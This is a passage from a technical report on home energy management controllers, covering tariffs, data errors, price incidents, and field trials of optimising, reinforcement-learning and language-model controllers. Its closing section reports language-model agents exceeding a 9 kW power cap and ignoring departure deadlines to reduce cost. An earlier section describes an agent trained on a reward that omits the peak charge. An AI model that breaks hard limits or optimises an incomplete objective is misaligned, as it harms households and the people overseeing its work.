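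A higher peak can be worth paying for if the controller plans it. Each extra kW costs €3.50 for the month and lets the household move one more kWh into each cheap hour. At a saving of €0.10 per kWh, the extra kW pays for itself after 35 hours of use. The peak charge can also discourage people from using more electricity when market prices are low, even though the grid has room for it, according to grid operator Fluvius' *Vervolgonderzoek naar tijdsafhankelijke tarieven en injectie* (2025).

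Because the meter averages over 15 minutes, the energy manager often has time to correct a mistake. If the house has drawn 9 kW for the first five minutes, cutting the draw to 1.5 kW for the remaining ten brings the average back to 4 kW. But the energy manager has to use the same quarter-hours as the meter. If its clock runs five minutes late, it will correct the average for the wrong 15 minutes.

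The controller also has to store the month's peak and reset it when a new month begins. If it still holds last month's peak of 9 kW, it will treat any draw up to 9 kW as free and set the same expensive peak again. If a restart erases the figure, the controller may needlessly limit the car to 2.5 kW for weeks.

Some controllers don't account for the peak. Ruddick and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents with a reward that covered the energy price, network charges and taxes but not the peak charge, although the final bill included it. An agent trained this way gets no reward for spreading out its consumption.

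### Wrong settings

Someone has to enter nearly every number in the formula as a setting and keep it up to date. A price sheet for July to September 2026 lists levies of 4.941 cents per kWh before VAT for a household using up to 20 MWh a year (Fluvius, 2026). Another sheet, in effect from 1 August, lists 4.600 cents (Fluvius, 2026). Anyone who entered the July figure for the whole quarter had the wrong value after a month.

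An error in a fixed levy matters when the controller compares importing with exporting, but not when it only compares import hours, because the levy is the same in each. Suppose someone leaves the €0.114 per kWh for network charges and taxes at zero. At a day-ahead price of 5 cents, the controller calculates that it can charge the battery for 6.5 cents per kWh. With 95% efficiency in each direction, each kWh taken out would cost 7.2 cents. When the day-ahead price reaches 12 cents in the evening, the controller exports at 11.1 cents for an apparent profit of 3.9 cents. The stored kWh actually cost 19.8 cents, so the household loses 8.7 cents on each one. At 10 kWh a night, that is €26 a month, while the app reports a profit.

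The structure of the bill can also change, and it differs between regions of the same country. *EV drivers face new Brussels three-tier electricity tariff regime* (newmobility.news, 2026) describes three systems within Belgium. Flanders charges for peaks at any hour, and in October 2025 its regulator had no plans to adjust that charge (*Flemish energy watchdog rejects cheaper afternoon grid tariff*, newmobility.news, 2025). Wallonia offers voluntary time blocks. Brussels will raise its capacity charge in 2028 and introduce a three-part time-of-use rate in 2030. A controller installed in Brussels today will probably still be running in 2030, so each tariff setting needs a start date and an end date, and the controller needs an alarm for when no valid tariff is left.

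### Wrong clocks and missing prices

Price services often label their data in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is two hours behind Belgian time in summer and one hour behind in winter. If a controller reads those labels as local time, a cheap period from 13:00 to 15:00 on a July afternoon appears to run from 11:00 to 13:00, and the car charges two hours too early. The error is hard to spot because the schedule looks sensible, and it shrinks to one hour in autumn.

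Clock changes also cause trouble. One day in March has 23 hours and one in October has 25, so the day's list of quarter-hourly prices has 92 or 100 entries instead of 96.

Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), the joint auction run by Europe's exchanges and grid operators, moved to 15-minute prices in all its price zones for delivery from 1 October 2025 (SDAC, 2025). Before then, most homes on dynamic tariffs had hourly prices, as in the contract Ruddick and colleagues used. Software that reads the first 24 values as hourly prices now applies the prices for midnight to 6 a.m. to the whole day.

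Software can handle all 96 values correctly and still apply the wrong contract terms, because some suppliers may continue to bill the average price of each hour. If the car needs 1.85 kWh in an hour, the controller can charge at 7.4 kW in the cheapest quarter or at 1.85 kW throughout. On an hourly contract the energy costs the same either way, but charging in one quarter adds 7.4 kW to the household's load and may set a new peak.

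Zero is the most dangerous substitute for a missing price, because an optimiser treats it as a very cheap interval and moves as much consumption there as it can. Yesterday's prices are a better guess, but prices from a sunny Sunday are a poor guide to Monday morning's. If the controller has no confirmed prices, it should stop trading, charge the car at moderate power in time for departure and store only surplus solar power.

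Missing measurements can also raise the bill. In Brussels, the device that read one home's grid connection failed for 20 hours. The software later returned the remaining readings in the wrong order, so the forecast showed 300 to 400 W of solar power in the middle of the night. Using this forecast, the controller charged the car close to the previous peak and exceeded it because there was no solar power. Ruddick and colleagues found that the day cost €2.20 more than in their simulation.

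### Lost export revenue and expensive heat

A battery that fills up from the grid overnight cannot store the next day's solar power. If the day-ahead price is 8 cents per kWh both at night and at noon, 10 kWh from the grid costs €2.10, and exporting the 10 kWh of displaced solar power brings in €0.71. The household is €1.39 worse off than if the battery had charged from the panels. If the price at noon is negative, the loss is larger because the household pays to export. If a rule or an inverter setting prevents export, the panels have to reduce their output and the energy is lost.

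Many heat pumps contain a backup heater for very cold days, an electric element like the one in a kettle. The element uses 10 kWh of electricity to produce 10 kWh of heat, while the heat pump itself needs about 3 kWh to produce the same amount. The firmware may switch the element on when the water is far below its setpoint. A controller causes this gap when it lets the house cool during expensive hours and then raises the setpoint by several degrees.

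Suppose electricity costs 21 cents per kWh in the evening and 11 cents at night. In the evening, the heat pump can produce 10 kWh of heat for €0.63. If the controller waits for the night rate and the backup heater takes over, the same heat costs €1.10. A 6 kW backup heater can also raise the monthly peak by up to 6 kW, which costs another €21. Controllers should therefore raise the setpoint in small steps and, where the heat pump allows it, lock out the backup heater except in very cold weather.

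### Two days with abnormal prices

Even a controller with correct settings can receive a price that makes no economic sense. On 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, an energy trading company, offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW of electricity in Finland for every hour of the next day. The Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), an information note from the Finnish delegation, reports that the offer equalled about half of the country's expected generation and was priced at −€500 per MWh.

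Kinect had meant to buy electricity. MTV Uutiset reported that the company's own inquiry found that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, and that a stand-in trader had submitted the offer unaware of the error. An industry representative wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts.

The Finnish price stayed at −€500 per MWh, or −50 cents per kWh, for ten hours. Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) gives an average of −€203 for the day, against €35.28 in the Nordic region. It gives the start time as 2 p.m., while the supplier Vaasan Sähkö's *Electricity market* (2023) gives 3 p.m., presumably because Finland is an hour ahead of the Central European time that the exchange uses.

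The exchanges refused to correct the offer, and Vaasan Sähkö confirmed that the price would stand. Fingrid, which runs the national grid, warned in *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023) that the price did not reflect the true state of the system. It asked people to use electricity as on a normal Friday, but Finnish consumption rose to its highest level of the year. Kinect bought back nearly all the missing electricity and reportedly lost about €50 million. In *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024), the Norwegian energy regulator NVE-RME found no breach by the exchange, Nord Pool, and noted that a separate Finnish investigation was still open.

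Seven months later, German customers had the opposite problem. According to SDAC's *report on the partial decoupling incident of June 25, 2024* (2024), a feature upgrade brought down the auction system of the power exchange EPEX SPOT at 10:08. EPEX SPOT deactivated the upgrade, but traders still had trouble connecting. At 13:05 the exchange missed the deadline to send its orders to the joint European auction and had to hold separate auctions for several countries.

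Germany, Austria and other countries therefore had two day-ahead prices for the same hours. The exchanges that had stayed in the joint auction published their prices at 14:09, and EPEX SPOT followed at 15:06. *Technical error at the EPEX*, a notice from the German supplier Ostrom to its customers, gives daily averages of €103.01 per MWh on the other exchanges and €492.04 at EPEX SPOT. A document from Berlin's state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin, gives a price of €2,325.83 per MWh for the most expensive hour, from six to seven in the morning. EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) maintains that its prices correctly reflected the orders it received.

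heise online's *Technical error on the electricity exchange* estimated that around 10 cents per kWh would have been realistic for that hour. Customers whose dynamic tariff followed EPEX SPOT faced about €2.33 before network charges. Charging a car at 7.4 kW from six to seven cost €17.24 instead of €0.74.

Some software displayed the wrong price of the two. mryoshii (2024), in *DESS Preis wird nicht aktuallisiert?*, reported that Victron's battery optimiser did not correctly show the price that applied to the home. Another user advised either accepting the prices as they were or switching the optimiser off for the day and adjusting the system by hand. SMARD, the German regulator's public data platform, lists a highest price of €235.52 for the quarter, so its series evidently leaves out the EPEX SPOT prices. A controller using that series would have worked with a tenth of the real price or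 less.

Such failures are rare. SDAC counted this as the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 daily auctions since 2014, about one every 20 months. SIDC (2025) reported another in an auction for trading within the day, but most household tariffs don't follow prices from those auctions.

### What to do with an extreme price

The controller needs to establish whether a price is the one in the household's contract, and how strange the price looks is a poor guide to this. An engineer would naturally have the controller reject implausible prices and use an average instead. On 26 June 2024 that safeguard would have been expensive for any household whose contract followed EPEX SPOT, because the implausible price applied to them.

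The best source is therefore the supplier's own price feed, with an independent source as a check. If the two disagree, the controller can plan with the higher price for imports and the lower one for exports. In the German case, this rule would have stopped the car from charging at six in the morning and the battery from emptying into the grid in the hope of earning €2.33 per kWh. It would have cost very little if the lower price had been correct. The controller should also check for new prices until late in the day. One that stopped checking at 14:30 would have missed the prices EPEX SPOT published at 15:06, and prices for the Nordic countries did not come out until 17:40.

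Extreme prices can still distort an optimiser's priorities even when they are confirmed. Many optimisers put a price on discomfort, for example €1 per hour for each degree below 20 °C. At €2.33 per kWh, running a heat pump at 2 kW for an hour costs €4.66, so the optimiser will let the room be four degrees too cold for that hour rather than pay. Minimum temperatures and battery reserves should be fixed limits that apply at any price. Capping the price inside the optimiser, say at €0.60, also helps, because the hour still counts as one of the most expensive of the day but no longer outweighs everything else.

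Strongly negative prices reward waste. After the Belgian contract's network charges and taxes, a household would have earned 37.5 cents for each kWh it used at the Finnish price of −50 cents. Running a 6 kW backup heater for ten hours with the windows open would have earned €22.50, ignoring the peak charge, and a simple cost optimiser would do this if it could. A controller can reasonably charge the car or the battery earlier than planned, within the usual power limits, but it should never use electricity for no purpose, whatever the price.

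Fingrid made its request in a press release at eight in the evening, and home controllers don't take press releases as input. A company that controls devices in thousands of homes therefore needs someone on duty who can limit how strongly the whole fleet responds to a price, and a tested way to do so.

### Measuring the harm

A high bill is no proof of a bad decision, because the month may simply have been cold. The usual measure is a counterfactual bill, the amount the same household would have paid in the same period if a plain rule had run its equipment:

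harm = actual bill − counterfactual bill

Ruddick and colleagues' plain rule used the battery only to store surplus solar power for the house and charged the car immediately at the highest permitted power. This rule was hard to beat, since in Brussels it cost about as much as the optimiser. They also simulated an optimiser with a perfect forecast on the same days, which shows roughly how much more money any controller could have saved.

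The two bills are comparable only if they cover the same service. A controller can look cheap by leaving the battery empty, the car half charged or the house cold at the end of the period. Ruddick and colleagues prevented this by charging every home battery to 100% at three each afternoon and bringing each car to its required level before departure. They also moved the controllers to different houses every 24 hours, so that a better battery or more solar panels didn't favor any one controller. A single household can't do that, so its counterfactual bill has to be simulated, and the accuracy of that bill depends on how well the simulation models the house.

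The measured harm can depend on which rule the controller is compared with. In the earlier example, the house drew 9 kW over a quarter-hour, 7.4 kW for the car and 1.6 kW for everything else. A rule that charges the car as soon as it arrives would have set the same 9 kW peak, so the controller did no harm compared with that rule. A timer that starts the car at eleven at night, when the rest of the house uses only 0.5 kW, would have set a peak of 7.9 kW, so the harm is €3.85. The harm is the full €17.50 compared with a wallbox that keeps the house at 4 kW.

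Advertised savings depend on the baseline in the same way. Neon, a German energy consultancy, calculated the yearly cost of charging an electric car in slides that the supplier naturstrom published. The cost was €537 at a fixed price and €530 on a dynamic tariff with immediate charging. Smart charging on the dynamic tariff reduced it to €373, and adding Germany's reduced network charges for controllable devices lowered it to €94. A seller can truthfully advertise the drop from €537 to €94 as an 82% saving, but smart charging alone saved €157, or 30%, on the same dynamic tariff. Some of the reduced network charges vary by time of day, so part of the remaining €279 also depends on good timing, but a controller shouldn't get credit for all of it. The fairest baseline is the rule and tariff the household would otherwise have used, and the seller should name both before installation.

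In a dispute, the quarter-hourly readings of the official meter are the best place to start, because the supplier bills from them. Putting the readings and the contract prices into the formula should reproduce the invoice. If it doesn't, the mistake may be in the billing rather than the controller. If it does, the invoice can be compared with the cost the controller calculated at the time. A constant difference per kWh suggests a wrong levy or tax, and a difference that follows the price curve with a delay suggests a time-zone error.

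The meter measures only the house as a whole, so its data show when the expensive quarter-hour occurred but not whether the car, the battery or the oven caused it. Finding the cause requires the controller's own log, with the price it received, the source of that price, the tariff settings in force, every command and the measured power of each device, all with times in UTC. Households should be able to download this log themselves, since the company that keeps it may also have to pay the compensation.

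## How learned and optimising controllers fail in real homes

Researchers test most home controllers only in simulation, where the battery follows every command and the meter never fails. In a spring 2024 trial in Brussels, Ruddick and colleagues ran four kinds of controller on real equipment, published the bills and worked out why some bills were much higher than in simulation.

### Four controllers, 48 days

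The trial ran from 11 April to 17 June. Its four replica houses had different solar panels and batteries of 3.55 to 15.3 kWh, but all replayed the same recorded household consumption and car charging sessions. Every 15 minutes, each controller sent one setpoint to the battery and one to the wallbox. The researchers used all 24 possible assignments of the four controllers to the houses twice each, in random order, so every controller spent 12 days in every house, or 48 days in total.

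| Controller | Measured bill | Bill in simulation | Grid import | Grid export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | €171.70 | €166.60 | 595 kWh | 91 kWh |
| Learned decision tree | €171.70 | €169.90 | 639 kWh | 142 kWh |
| Model predictive control | €172.80 | €157.80 | 695 kWh | 191 kWh |
| Reinforcement learning, still in training | €216.10 | €208.60 | 992 kWh | 458 kWh |

The first three bills differ by at most €1.10, or about two cents a day. A single coding error added more than four times that €1.10 to the optimiser's bill in one day, so the order of the three bills is not meaningful.

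Each of the three controllers did well on a different part of the bill. The rules imported the least electricity, which kept network charges and taxes low. The tree charged cars slowly and had the lowest peak charge, while the optimiser had the lowest energy cost. None of them came close to the simulated optimiser with a perfect forecast, whose bill would have been between €137.90 and €139.50. Neither the tree nor the optimiser achieved any of the possible saving of about €33.

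### Why the learning agent's bill is no verdict

The reinforcement-learning agents, one per house, cost €44.40 more than the rules. They bought 396 kWh more from the grid and sold 367 kWh more back to it. Network charges and taxes of 11.4 cents per imported kWh added €45 for the extra imports, roughly the whole difference.

A fully trained agent might behave quite differently. Before the trial, each agent learned to imitate the fixed rules from three months of data. It then kept learning in the house by exploring, adding random noise to its setpoints to find out whether other choices worked better. In twelve days, each agent gained only 1,152 quarter-hours of experience.

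*How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (Ruddick, 2026) compares this with an earlier simulation study, in which an agent took about 18.6 weeks to reach 95% of an optimiser's performance and about two years to match it. The Brussels agents were improving in three of the four houses, where the gap between their reward and the perfect forecast's shrank by 2.5 to 4.3 cents with each day of training. In the fourth house, the gap widened slightly.

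At the trial's extra cost of about €0.93 a day, 18.6 weeks of training would still cost the household about €120. The total would be lower if the agent improved steadily during training.

### What an agent learns when a cost is missing

More training would not have corrected the agents' goal because their reward left out the peak charge. The reward included only the other costs of each quarter-hour and a €1 penalty if the safety layer had to correct a command.

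Suppose a car needs 7.4 kWh within two hours. The wholesale price is 10 cents per kWh in the first hour and 12 cents in the second, the rest of the house draws 1 kW, and the month's peak so far is 5 kW. Charging at 3.7 kW for both hours keeps the house at 4.7 kW and adds nothing to the peak charge. Charging at 7.4 kW in the first hour saves 8 cents on energy but raises the peak to 8.4 kW, which costs €11.90. The Brussels reward leaves out the peak charge, so an agent trained on it gets 8 cents more for the second choice. Further learning will make the agent choose this option more reliably, and its training curve will not reveal the problem.

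Adding the peak charge to the reward would not have been enough, because the agents did not receive the month's peak so far. Their inputs were the household's consumption, the solar power, the state of charge of the battery and the car, the current price, the hour and the day of the week. An agent can't determine from these whether drawing 7 kW will add €15.75 to the bill or nothing. The agents also had no future prices to show whether electricity would be cheaper in two hours, whereas the optimiser had the prices for the rest of the trial day.

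The agents' discount factor, which sets the weight given to future rewards, was another limitation. At 0.7 per quarter-hour, a euro saved one hour later counted for 24 cents and a euro saved three hours later for only 1.4 cents. Such a low value may help an agent learn quickly, but gives it almost no reason to buy cheap electricity at night for use the next evening.

The reward design needs as much testing as the learning itself. In *Reinforcement Learning for Multicarrier Energy Management*, Andrés Rodríguez de Trío (2025) tried eight combinations of rewards in a simulated Dutch house with a battery, an electric car, a heat pump and heat storage. The rewards covered grid costs, undercharging the car and breaking limits. Adding an optional term that discouraged the agent from moving towards a limit made its performance much more consistent.

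The best agent had 4% higher grid costs than an optimiser that planned a day ahead, but it charged the car more reliably. The optimiser sometimes saved money by leaving the car short of its required charge.

### The 19 lost days

The Brussels trial ran for 67 days, but only 48 were usable. The other 19 (28%) were lost for reasons that had little to do with forecasts or plans.

Tripped breakers cost eight days. Six of them came from a breaker in house 2 that was too weak for the electric heaters, which was a fault in the test installation. The other two came from the main breaker of house 3, and there the control software had the wrong limit. It limited active power, the part of the power that does useful work. A breaker responds to the total current, which also includes reactive power, the part that flows back and forth without doing any work. Apparent power combines the two:

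apparent power² = active power² + reactive power²

The breaker was rated for an apparent power of 9.2 kVA, or 40 A at 230 V. Because the heaters also drew reactive power, they reached 40 A at only about 8.7 kW of active power. At the software's limit of 9.2 kW, the current would have been about 42 A. The overload lasted long enough to trip the breaker, and the researchers corrected the limit on 21 May. Other homes will have a different ratio of active to apparent power, so a builder should measure the current rather than copy the 8.7 kW limit.

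The researchers lost five days to batteries that stopped responding to commands. One didn't respond until somebody reset it by hand, which took two days. Another stopped responding when it was full, and they lost three days before they fixed it. They first capped its charge at 95%, which didn't help, and then solved the problem by having the fixed rules take over the battery above 95%.

Four days were lost to software failures. A server restart interrupted the control program for two of them, and an unhandled error stopped it for the other two. The remaining two days were lost when a grid meter failed.

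The bills in the table leave out all 19 days, so they compare the controllers only on days when the equipment worked. That is a fair way to compare controllers, but it makes the system as a whole look better than it was, because a household would have had to pay for the excluded days too.

### Errors that raised the bill

The optimiser's real bill was €15 higher than its simulated one, by far the largest gap among the four controllers. Ruddick and colleagues examined three days when the real cost exceeded the simulated cost by more than €1, and found that a different mistake caused the gap each day.

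The most expensive failure was a car that the optimiser missed. The car arrived in the first quarter-hour of a trial day, after the optimiser had already chosen its setpoints, and its stay was so short that it had to charge at full power. In the simulation, the battery discharged at the same time and prevented a new peak, but in the house it didn't, and the day cost €4.80 more. The researchers traced this to a coding error that affected only the first interval of a day. However, any controller that decides every 15 minutes can similarly miss a car that arrives just after a decision and starts charging at once.

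The second was the €2.20 lost because the optimiser forecast solar power at night, after the software failed to sort the meter's readings by time. The meter had been working again for about 17 hours when the optimiser raised the car's charging power at midnight, so an alarm for missing readings would have cleared long before the loss. Checking that the solar forecast was zero at night would have caught the error.

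The third mistake was a difference between the simulated and live software. If the forecast departure time was later than the end of the trial day, the simulated optimiser changed it to 15:00. Somebody forgot to include this correction in the live version, which cost €1.70.

Adding all three errors to the simulation raised the bill from €157.80 to €165.00, which accounts for about half of the gap. Part of the rest came from holding the battery at a fixed power for 15 minutes. For example, a battery might discharge at a steady 2 kW while the house draws 4 kW for the first half of the interval and nothing for the second. The battery's output matches the average load, but the house still imports 0.25 kWh and then exports 0.25 kWh, which loses about 3.5 cents at a wholesale price of 8 cents per kWh.

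Over the trial, these back-and-forth flows added €2.70 to the bill under the optimiser and €8.90 under the learning agents, but only €0.50 under the rules, which let the battery follow the load. Ruddick and colleagues suggest giving the battery a target for power at the grid connection instead of a fixed charging or discharging power, but they have not tested this.

The decision tree also received a value for the car's state of charge that was 100 times too small for the first four days, perhaps because one program used fractions and another percentages. The error affected only one charging session and did little harm. House 1's tree, for example, didn't use the car's state of charge at all. The same error could do more harm in a controller that calculates how long the car needs to charge. If a 60 kWh car were at 40%, the controller would read 0.4% and calculate that reaching 80% at 7.4 kW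 would take 6.8 hours instead of 3.4.

The tree's more expensive problem was its training data. The search tested a million candidate trees in each of five runs per house, but it scored them all only on data from January to March. In house 3, which had the largest battery, the winning tree charged the battery from midnight until three in the afternoon. That may well make sense in winter, when the panels produce little, but from April to June it filled the battery from the grid when the panels could have supplied the electricity a few hours later.

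A perfect forecast would have cut the bill by 33% in house 3, compared with 10 to 15% in the other three houses. In simulation, replacing the tree's battery strategy in house 3 with the plain rule cut the tree's total bill by €10.50. Testing more candidates would not have helped, because none of the data came from a sunny spring.

The optimiser's model also left out some of the batteries' behaviour. Two of them stopped discharging at 5% charge, and one of these lost 500 W of power at 10%. A third could keep discharging below 10%, but if it paused, it had to charge back above 10% before it could discharge again. Its reported charge also jumped from 85% to 95% whenever it recalibrated. The researchers found no mention of the rules for discharging at low charge in the makers' documentation. The optimiser therefore planned to use power that the batteries didn't deliver, and the grid had to supply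 it.

### A learning controller in an occupied house

The Brussels houses were unoccupied, so there were no residents to report discomfort. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Both adjusted the heat pump's thermostat once an hour. Model predictive control ran in February and March 2023 and reinforcement learning in January and February 2025, with 23 usable days of data from each. The reinforcement learning controller fitted a simple thermal model to the house, used it to plan, and updated it every night.

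After adjusting for the weather, the researchers found that the optimiser used 18.1% less electricity than a constant setpoint and the learning controller 20.9% less. The 95% confidence intervals are wide because the data cover so few days, at about 4 to 31% for the optimiser and about 3 to 38% for the learning controller. The difference between the two controllers could easily be chance.

The house was also colder under both controllers, averaging 19.1 °C with the optimiser and 18.3 °C with the learning controller, compared with 19.9 °C with the constant setpoint. The residents' preferred temperatures averaged 19.5 °C. When the researchers adjusted for indoor temperature as well, the savings fell to 11.3% for the optimiser and 8.0% for the learning controller. More than half of the learning controller's apparent saving therefore came from heating the house less.

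The residents reported discomfort three times under the learning controller. The first report came on the second day, when the temperature dropped and the controller had not yet learned to give comfort enough weight. The other two came in mid-February, even though the house was at the 18 °C the residents had asked for at that time.

Some of what the controller learned was physically impossible. Its estimate of the effective window area, which determines how much the sun warms the house, became negative, so sunshine cooled the rooms in its model. Mulayim and colleagues had trained it mostly on periods with a constant setpoint, which contain little information about how the house responds to heating. The controller also planned electrical power but could only send a temperature, and it measured temperature in the return air duct while the thermostat used its own sensor. It still saved energy,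 so energy savings do not prove that a controller's model is correct.

Lost commands are a particular problem for a controller that learns as it runs. If a command to raise the setpoint never reaches the thermostat, an optimiser with a fixed model loses an hour of heating. A learning controller may also record the command as carried out and, because the house didn't get warmer, learn that heating has little effect. This error then affects its later commands. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and training the controller only on intervals when the command took effect.

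The learning controller lost about seven days of the month to five interruptions, all caused by failures of outside services or measurements. The share was similar in Brussels. Commercial products should be more reliable than research installations, but buyers should ask what share of time they lose to such failures.

### How an operator would notice

Most of these failures left the controller running and sending plausible commands. An operator would have had to look for the following signs.

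| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Reward without the peak charge | The controller's own score improves while the invoice or the complaints get worse |
| Unrepresentative data | Tree trained in winter and used in spring | One house or season falls behind the plain rule while the others don't |
| Bad sensor input | Readings in the wrong order; a value 100 times too small | Impossible values, such as solar power at midnight or a parked car that suddenly loses most of its charge |
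| Wrong device model | Batteries that stop discharging early | Measured power differs from the setpoint repeatedly under the same conditions |
| Exploration | Agents that bought and sold far more than the rules did | Setpoints vary in nearly identical situations, and imports and exports rise together |
| Coding error | Departure correction missing from the live software | Replaying the day in simulation produces different commands from those in the log |

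Ruddick and colleagues say they would have struggled to find the optimiser's errors without a simulation to compare it with. The rules and the tree, which had simpler models and fewer inputs, had no similar errors. A more complex controller therefore also needs a second copy, run on recorded data, to show what it should have done.

### Do simple rules still match learned control?

On real hardware in Brussels, the rules outperformed the optimiser. Simulations suggest that a better implementation would have changed the result, because the optimiser's simulated bill was about 5% lower than that of the rules once its three errors were removed. But the researchers found those errors after seeing the results, and they made no similar corrections to the rules. A rule that charged the car more slowly might also have done better.

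The Indiana trial doesn't settle the question either, because a constant setpoint is a weak baseline. The residents wanted 18 °C at night and 20 °C during the day, which a cheap timer could have delivered. Mulayim and colleagues didn't compare their controller with one, so we can't tell how much of the saving required learning or optimisation.

There is little other field evidence. Before the Indiana trial, Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning for home heating and cooling, across four studies. In *AI-Driven Home Energy Management System for Profit and Grid Stability*, Michelin (2025) connected a learning agent to a real 22 kWh battery in Stockholm and reported no violations of its charging limits in the final deployment. However, the real-world test lasted only a couple of days, and the comparison with other strategies was simulated.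 A controller that broke a limit on one day in ten would still have an 81% chance of completing two days without a violation.

The only results covering a whole year come from simulations. Ruddick modelled 500 Belgian homes with different combinations of heat pumps, water heaters, car chargers and solar panels, but no home batteries. He trained the trees on all of 2022 and tested them on 2023, which avoids the seasonal mistake made in Brussels. Compared with fixed rules, the trees saved an average of €82.50 a year and the optimiser saved €116.60. With a perfect forecast, the saving would have been €177.40.

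Even in simulation, the optimiser sometimes left the car undercharged. On a March weekend in one house, it predicted that the car would stay until Sunday at 12:30 and scheduled most of the charging for Sunday to use solar power. The car left on Saturday at 18:00 without a full battery. The rule that charges at full power straight away did not have this problem.

Ruddick cites advertised prices of €280 to €680 for a professionally supplied energy manager, plus subscriptions of up to €360 a year. The optimiser's saving of €116.60 a year would cover the price of the device in 2.4 to 5.8 years without a subscription, but would not cover even a subscription of €10 a month. Ruddick concludes that the average saving does not yet justify the cost and effort, although poorly insulated homes and homes with car chargers or solar panels gain more.

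Setting up the controller can cost more than the device. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that fitting their optimiser to another house would take nine engineer-days, and fitting their learning controller would take six. An engineer-day can cost more than $1,000 in the United States, which they equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home. Installation would have to be almost fully automatic before either controller could compete with a rule that comes free with the battery.

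## How language-model agents fail at energy control

Setting up a controller is expensive partly because someone has to turn a household's habits into numbers. A language model can do some of that work. The damage a mistake does depends on whether a person reads the model's output, an optimiser uses it as a setting, or a device carries it out.

### What each role can break

A model that only explains bills and schedules can mislead the resident but can't switch anything on or off. Jung (2026), in *Multi-Agent Home Energy Management Assistant*, tested an assistant that analyses consumption, answers general questions and controls simulated devices. Another language model played the resident. Of the assistant's 778 numerical claims, 95.9% were within 5% of the true value and about 32 were not. Such an error does harm only when someone acts on it, for example if an owner lowers the battery's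 reserve because the assistant overstated how long a full battery would run the house.

A model has more influence when it turns a request into settings for an optimiser. If the model stores a minimum temperature of 15 °C instead of 18 °C, the optimiser will produce a schedule that satisfies every constraint but leaves the house cold. Michelon and colleagues measured how often a model stored the right values for eight such settings, again with simulated residents. The best of their three small models got 97% right when the answers were clear and 79% when they were vague, an average of 88%. If the errors were independent, all eight settings would be right in only 0.88⁸, or 36%, of households. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the test required exact matches, even for capital letters in a city's name, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Showing the resident the eight values before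 anything runs would catch many of the remaining errors.

An agent that commits schedules determines when the car charges and what else runs at the same time. It can leave the car uncharged, exceed the grid limit or set an expensive monthly peak. Any harm usually comes some hours after the agent commits the schedule, so other software has time to check the schedule.

An agent that commands devices directly can cause almost any harm that the devices' interfaces allow, often immediately. Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, gave a language model a much narrower role. Every five minutes, the model picked one of four trained controllers to run the heat pump in a simulated house. If it returned a malformed answer twice in a row, the system used a preset controller from the four.

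With GPT-4.1 as the model, the system scored 5.1% more reward than the best of the four controllers used alone. With two smaller models, it scored 6% and 8% less. The fallback caught malformed answers but not poor choices in well-formed answers.

The models in that test took 1 to 3.3 seconds per decision, compared with 14 milliseconds for a learned controller. GPT-4.1 also cost about $0.55 a day, or $200 a year, which is more than the average household saved with an optimiser in Ruddick's Belgian simulations. Demirel and colleagues consider language models unsuitable for safety-critical low-level control.

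### Ordinary days and days with a conflict

Jonah and colleagues had five models commit to schedules for a washing machine (2 kW for two hours), a dishwasher (1.8 kW for an hour and a half) and a car (7.4 kW for six hours). They used British half-hourly prices from 12 days between April and June 2026, some calm and some volatile, and ran each model three times on each day's prices. They compared the results with the lowest possible cost, calculated by an exact optimiser that solves a day in under a second.

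On these ordinary days, four of the models scheduled every appliance in every run, and Llama-3.3 did so in 97% of runs. Each model's median cost was at most 0.01% above the optimum. Most of the bad schedules from Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 fell on days with volatile or negative prices. Qwen-3's worst schedule cost 123% more than the optimum, but the optimal bill on such a day may be so small that the percentage exaggerates the loss.

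Jonah and colleagues also ran three of the models over seven consecutive days. The agents' bills came to between £24.63 and £25.00, compared with £24.62 for a conventional optimiser that looked only at prices and £51.27 for a timer that starts everything at midnight. The savings therefore come from good scheduling on a dynamic tariff, which doesn't require a language model. The model lets the resident ask for that scheduling in plain English.

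The results changed when the cheapest schedule broke a rule. Jonah and colleagues wrote 13 scenarios of this kind. In four, the cheapest charging window ended after the car had to leave. Two capped the appliances' combined power at 9 kW, three used irregular calendars such as a night shift, and two contained requests that no schedule could meet. In another, the resident asked for overnight charging although the calendar showed a departure at 05:30. In the last, the price tool returned an error on the first call.

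Each model ran every scenario three times with a plain prompt and three times with a guided prompt, for a total of 78 runs. The guided prompt told the agent to put hard limits ahead of cost and to report impossible requests. The table's results for each prompt are calculated from the success rates that Jonah and colleagues list for each type of conflict.

| Model | Exact optimum on ordinary days | Correct under conflict | With plain prompt | With guided prompt |
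|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 72% | 64% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 65% | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 50% | 62% | 38% |

GPT-4o-mini exceeded the 9 kW cap in every run that had one, although it found the exact optimum in every ordinary run. The car draws 7.4 kW, and adding the washing machine brings the total to 9.4 kW. All three appliances together draw 11.2 kW, or about 49 A at 230 V, which is more than what tripped the main breaker in the Brussels trial.

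These schedules and the ones that ignored the early departure cost on average 152.9% less than the best permitted schedule. A saving of more than 100% is possible only because negative prices can turn a cost into income. Ranking agents by cost alone would have rewarded schedules that broke the rules.

Jonah and colleagues fixed a rule in advance for picking one model for further tests. They compared models first on ordinary-day results, then on deadlines and the reporting of impossible requests, and finally on price. They picked GPT-4o-mini, but the rule left out the power cap and the conflicting instruction, the two kinds of conflict that this model got wrong every time.

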